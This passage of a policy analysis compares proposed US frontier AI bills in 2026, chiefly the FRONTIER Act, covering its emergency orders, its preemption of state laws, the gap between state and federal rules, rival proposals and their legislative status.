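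The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, with redactions where necessary. A provisional order that expired could remain unpublished, but congressional committees would receive a copy within three days.

These powers would do little about open weights that are already public. An order applies to modified versions of a model, but it binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, so a stranger running a downloaded copy would probably not be bound. The powers would be useful mainly before the weights are released, but the bill gives officials no routine test for deciding when to use them.

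The bill also does not mention the review framework, which could continue in secret. Its reporting rules would work fairly well alongside the current review. Giving a model to officials for testing does not count as deployment, so the developer would not have to publish a transparency report then. If the developer next gave the model to trusted partners under security-related confidentiality terms, it could delay the public report until a wider release, provided the Under Secretary had received the report.

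The FRONTIER Act would, however, limit informal federal pressure. Section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could challenge attempts to do so by other means in court. Officials could still use export controls or other powers for lesser risks, and might describe their concerns as lesser risks to use those powers. Anthropic has reportedly given lawmakers a draft that would go further and confine government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics called the draft autocratic and accused technology companies of dictating acceptable body counts, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

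Trahan argues that a civilian agency should handle oversight, and the bill assigns it to the Commerce Department. The Treasury and security agencies lead the current review, whereas under the bill a civilian official would make rules in public. This seems better for rules that companies and customers have to understand, although the NSA knows more about cyberattacks and the bill gives it no formal role. Civilian control does not guarantee fair treatment, since Commerce issued the June directive against Anthropic, so the duties to give reasons and hold hearings matter more than which department is in charge.

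The new office may also be too weak for its job. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill authorises no general budget for the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related complaint. King notes that the sponsors' June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on 4 June. The draft also covered employment, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how CAISI would have licensed the verifiers and received incident reports. The draft's framework rules applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI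 regulation bill*. The July bill replaced the revenue test with the three tiers, created the Under Secretary, added the emergency orders and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents.

Preemption caused the most opposition. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states objected, according to King. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a ceiling on state regulation instead of a floor, according to ArcaMax. A coalition including Encode collected more than 3,800 signatures from Massachusetts voters asking Trahan not to support it. Some conservatives also disliked it, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter".

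The sponsors narrowed the clause to disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, then backed the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

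Two changes had the opposite effect. The draft's preemption clause and its disclosure and audit rules would have expired after three years, but the July version is permanent. The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections. Employees could report an incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it. California's protections might survive, because the preemption clause covers reports by developers and does not mention reports by their staff.

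### The gap between state and federal rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation's main remaining objection, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the federal system of private verifiers would take years to build. Suppose a future Congress passes the same text, it becomes law on 1 March 2027, and Commerce licenses the first available IVO a year later.

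| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Preemption begins; developers owe transparency reports with new models |
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the three sets of rules and the incident-reporting system |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| 1 March 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| About 1 September 2029 | First IVO reports due, at the latest |

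California's requirement to publish a framework would end a year before the federal requirement began. For up to six months, developers might have nowhere to send the required incident reports. Most would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but a company could weaken its framework during that year without breaking either law. The wait for adequacy assessments would be longer, though no state requires them yet.

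The clause is also ambiguous because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations on developers, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new. Companies would surely disagree, since according to Trahan's summary the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Rep. Lori Trahan tells critics of preemption that it now covers only the issues the federal rules address. Obernolte adds in his release that one standard prevents a patchwork of state laws. These arguments address the complaint about preemption's breadth better than the one about its timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute suggested in Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that states keep their laws until the federal replacements are ready. That would add little burden for companies, since they already have to comply with California's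 law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model by weighing the benefits against the risks, though it accepts that emergency orders are a useful check. Still, many safety groups regard the bill as a major advance. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he said it still had flaws. TechNet, an industry association, was more cautious and welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation.

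### Other federal proposals

| Proposal | What developers publish | Who checks | Government review before release | Open weights | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, transparency reports, redacted audits and assessments | Auditors, licensed IVOs and Commerce | None required; emergency orders possible | Covered | Overridden on three subjects |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Training data summaries, test results, risks and computing power | Federal Trade Commission | None | "Fully open-source" models exempt | Kept |
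| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No public framework; information goes to the government | Energy Department | Compulsory | Covered above the computing threshold | Kept |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frameworks and transparency reports | Independent auditors and CAISI | Compulsory, but cannot block release | Precautions depend on how the model is deployed | Overridden |

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would require developers to disclose information about their models but not to publish a safety framework. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it in the House on 26 March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission would write rules on disclosing training data, known risks and performance in areas such as biological weapons and medical advice. A company could satisfy some or all of these rules with a system card.

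The bill exempts a "fully open-source model" without defining the term. It also covers downloadable models, with a threshold of 10 million downloads a month, so the exemption probably does not include every model with public weights. It may apply only when the developer also publishes the training data and code. That would be a sensible exemption from a disclosure law, because outsiders would already have most of the information.

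H.R. 8094 is stricter than the FRONTIER Act because it does not let companies redact trade secrets. That is sure to provoke the objection xAI raised against California's training-data law. Companies can, however, redact what they send to the FTC on security grounds, so even the regulator might not see everything. Industry also wants one federal standard, and this bill would add to state rules. Beyer defends the bill in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, saying that the sponsors have consulted developers and want to avoid both Europe's "heavy-touch" approach and the "Wild West".

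Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make testing compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and give the Energy Department 90 days to start. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the tests would cover loss of control, "scheming behavior", weaponisation and threats to civil liberties, and some would be classified. The tests are meant to give the government data for deciding how to manage these risks. The public could not check classified results any more easily than today's reviews. But developers of open-weight models, who can avoid testing under the review framework, would have to submit them for testing.

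OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the provisions that the state laws share and then overrides those laws. CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the evaluation would therefore matter only if CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. She also notes that nobody would judge whether a company's redactions were justified, a problem the FRONTIER Act partly solves.

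OpenAI presents its plan as a way to focus on severe risks without burdening startups. Khan replies that audits and tests could still make it expensive for a startup to enter the frontier market, depending on the threshold and who pays. Anthropic's June proposal was stricter. It resembled aviation safety rules and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

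*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would give the government much more of the work. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level, much as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies during development, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences. A public scale would solve the problem of every developer writing its own thresholds, but it would be difficult to finish in six months because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure loss of control. In response to doubts about federal ability, the paper argues that the government has managed dangerous technologies before.

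On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation in October and supported a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Londono (2026) replied for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it overrode state rules. This disagreement is probably harder to settle than the one over publishing frameworks, which OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the safety groups now support.

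### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these proposals is known to have become law or passed either chamber by early December:

- **FRONTIER Act:** The House referred it to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action.
- **Great American AI Act:** The June text remained a discussion draft, and its sponsors moved the core of it into the FRONTIER Act.
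- **AI Foundation Model Transparency Act:** It was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), and there is no known vote since.
- **Hawley-Blumenthal bill:** There is no known committee or floor vote.
- **Blueprints and principles:** The proposals from OpenAI and Cantwell and the November paper are not bills.

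On 16 September, Trahan, Beyer, Obernolte and seven other members urged House leaders to act on AI legislation immediately, calling the summer's incidents "warning shots" (Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). The next day, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced.
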